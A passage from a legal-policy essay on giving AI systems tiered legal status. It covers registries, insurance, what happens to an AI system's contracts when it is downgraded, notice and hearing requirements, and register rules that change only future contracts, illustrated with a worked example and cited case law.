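Karnow does not describe how the registry would regrade an agent, but an insurer could change the premium at renewal. If an update raised the yearly chance of a $5 million claim from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected yearly cost would rise from $500 to $5,000. A registry that failed to notice would lose its own money, so it has a better reason to keep its grades current than most public agencies have. That incentive works poorly for rare disasters, because a registry could undercharge for years without a claim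 and then go bankrupt after the first one.

A program that rewrites itself may no longer resemble the one the registry examined by the time it causes damage. To address this, Karnow proposed attaching an encrypted tag to every message a certified agent sends. The tag would show that a message came from a certified program, but not that the program was still as safe as when it was tested, so the registry would also need a way to cancel tags quickly.

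### Fixed categories, changing members

Merrill and Smith's *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000) explains why legal systems recognize only a short list of property rights. If the owner of a watch could sell someone the right to own it on Mondays, both of them might be satisfied, but from then on anyone buying a used watch would have to find out whether somebody else owned it on Mondays. The two people who created the right would not bear the burden of all that checking. A short list of standard rights reduces this burden. Merrill and Smith think legislators should be the ones to change the list, because a new statute gives everyone notice at once and normally applies only to the future.

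The same concern applies to anyone who signs a contract with an AI system and needs to know whether it can be held to its promises. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking apart the traditional bundle of rights and responsibilities and assembling different combinations for different purposes. This could give each kind of system a status that suits it, but a small business could not be expected to study dozens of them. In Kaplow's sense of cost, a flat ban is the cheapest rule for outsiders, because they always deal with the person or company behind the system, provided they can find one.

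Capability, by contrast, can change overnight, for example when a developer installs an update that makes a system much better at managing money or much more likely to make promises it cannot keep. This is a reason to let individual systems move between tiers, but the tiers themselves can stay the same. Company law already works like this. There are only a few common types of company, and outsiders know roughly what each can do, although thousands of individual companies open, close or change type every week.

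Hansmann and Kraakman (2002) support this distinction in *Property, Contract, and Verification*. In their view, property law is mainly concerned with whether outsiders can verify who holds which right, so a good register makes it practical to allow more kinds of rights. A legislature could therefore create two or three tiers with fixed legal effects and let an agency decide which systems belong in each. An outsider would need to learn the tiers once and then look up a system's current tier in the register.

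That entry may still change before a long contract ends. If a system has a 20 percent chance of losing its status each year, it has about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of losing it during a three-year contract. Whether anyone would sign such a contract depends on what happens to the contract if the system loses its status.

### When a system moves down a tier

A hypothetical country has two legal tiers for AI systems. A system in the lower tier is its owner's tool. A system in the upper tier can hold money and sign contracts in its own name as long as it passes a yearly reliability test. A translation system in the upper tier has $500,000 in its account. A publisher has paid it $200,000 in advance and received half the work. A cloud company has agreed to rent it computers for eight more months at $30,000 a month. If that deal ended now, the cloud company could recover two-thirds of the remaining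 $240,000 in rent by renting the computers to someone else.

The developer then installs an update, the system fails its test and the agency moves it to the lower tier. The publisher could lose $100,000 and the cloud company $80,000, depending on what the law does with existing contracts:

| Effect on existing contracts | Publisher loses | Cloud company loses | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| They end and the owner takes the account | $100,000 | $80,000 | $500,000 |
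| They end and a trustee pays claims first | Nothing | Nothing | $320,000, less the trustee's fees |
| They continue, but the system cannot sign new ones | Nothing, if it finishes the work | Nothing | $260,000, less other costs |

The first rule rewards the owner for the system's failure, so any law that gives the owner the money should also give the owner the debts. Ohio's bill bars AI systems from owning anything and assigns their assets to whoever is responsible for "development, deployment, or operation". Those could be three different companies, and the bill does not specify which has priority.

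An even harsher law could treat the contracts as if they had never existed. In 1991 Britain's highest court ruled that local councils had never had the power to make interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on interest rates. The swaps were void, and banks lost hundreds of millions of pounds and spent years in court trying to recover some of it. Company law once had a similar rule for contracts outside a company's stated purposes, but many legislatures have since abolished it or protected outsiders who acted in good faith.

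A trustee is the safest choice if the system has become unreliable, because someone else takes over its affairs. But if the account held only $120,000, the publisher and the cloud company would each recover two-thirds of their claims and lose $60,000 between them. Compulsory insurance, or a fund like Karnow's, could cover the difference. Making the developer pay would also be reasonable, since its update caused the system to fail and it could have tested the update first. Otherwise a developer could get its system out of a bad contract by degrading the system.

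### Notice and a hearing

In the United States, the required procedure would depend on whether officials changed the tier of one AI system or of a whole class. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged individually for paving a street. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization*, it required no hearing when the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. A legislature or agency that raised the reliability standard for every AI system could probably do so without individual hearings. An agency that found one system unreliable would probably owe it a hearing if the law had made that system a legal person with property at stake.

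If a system lost its legal standing immediately, it could not appeal. Legislators would have to let it keep enough standing to contest the decision, or appoint someone to contest it on its behalf. Delaware does something similar for companies, which can generally sue and be sued for three years after they dissolve. The agency could still suspend a dangerous system right away and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

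The agency should also tell the publisher and the cloud company about the change. In *Tulsa Professional Collection Services v. Pope* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a dead person's known creditors were entitled to direct notice before a court procedure cut off their claims, and that a newspaper announcement was not enough. By the same reasoning, the agency should write to every business it knows has a contract with the system. For everyone else, a change in the register may have to be enough.

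### A register that changes only the future

Germany's commercial register shows how a register can protect outsiders. If a company dismisses a manager but does not register the dismissal, it generally cannot rely on the dismissal against someone who did not know about it. Once the dismissal is published, outsiders have to accept it, unless they acted within the first 15 days and can prove that they neither knew nor should have known about it. An AI register could use the same rule, so that a contract signed before the agency published a system's new tier would stand, while one signed later would not bind the system.

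A fifteen-day grace period would be too long for software that can sign thousands of contracts in an afternoon. Other software could check the register before each deal, so a few minutes might be enough, with a longer period for people who deal with the system in person.

Applying a change only to new contracts works well when officials have raised the standard and the system is as reliable as before. The publisher still gets its translations, and nobody has to guess in 2026 which test will apply in 2029. But a system that failed because it had become dangerous would keep performing its old contracts for another eight months. The agency therefore needs two procedures, one that applies ordinary regrading only to new contracts and one that appoints a trustee for systems that must stop.

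Neither procedure would suit protections that a system had for its own sake. A person who falls into a coma can no longer sign a contract but keeps the right not to be harmed. Similarly, if legislators one day protected AI systems from cruelty because they might suffer, an update that made a system worse at managing money would be no reason to withdraw that protection.
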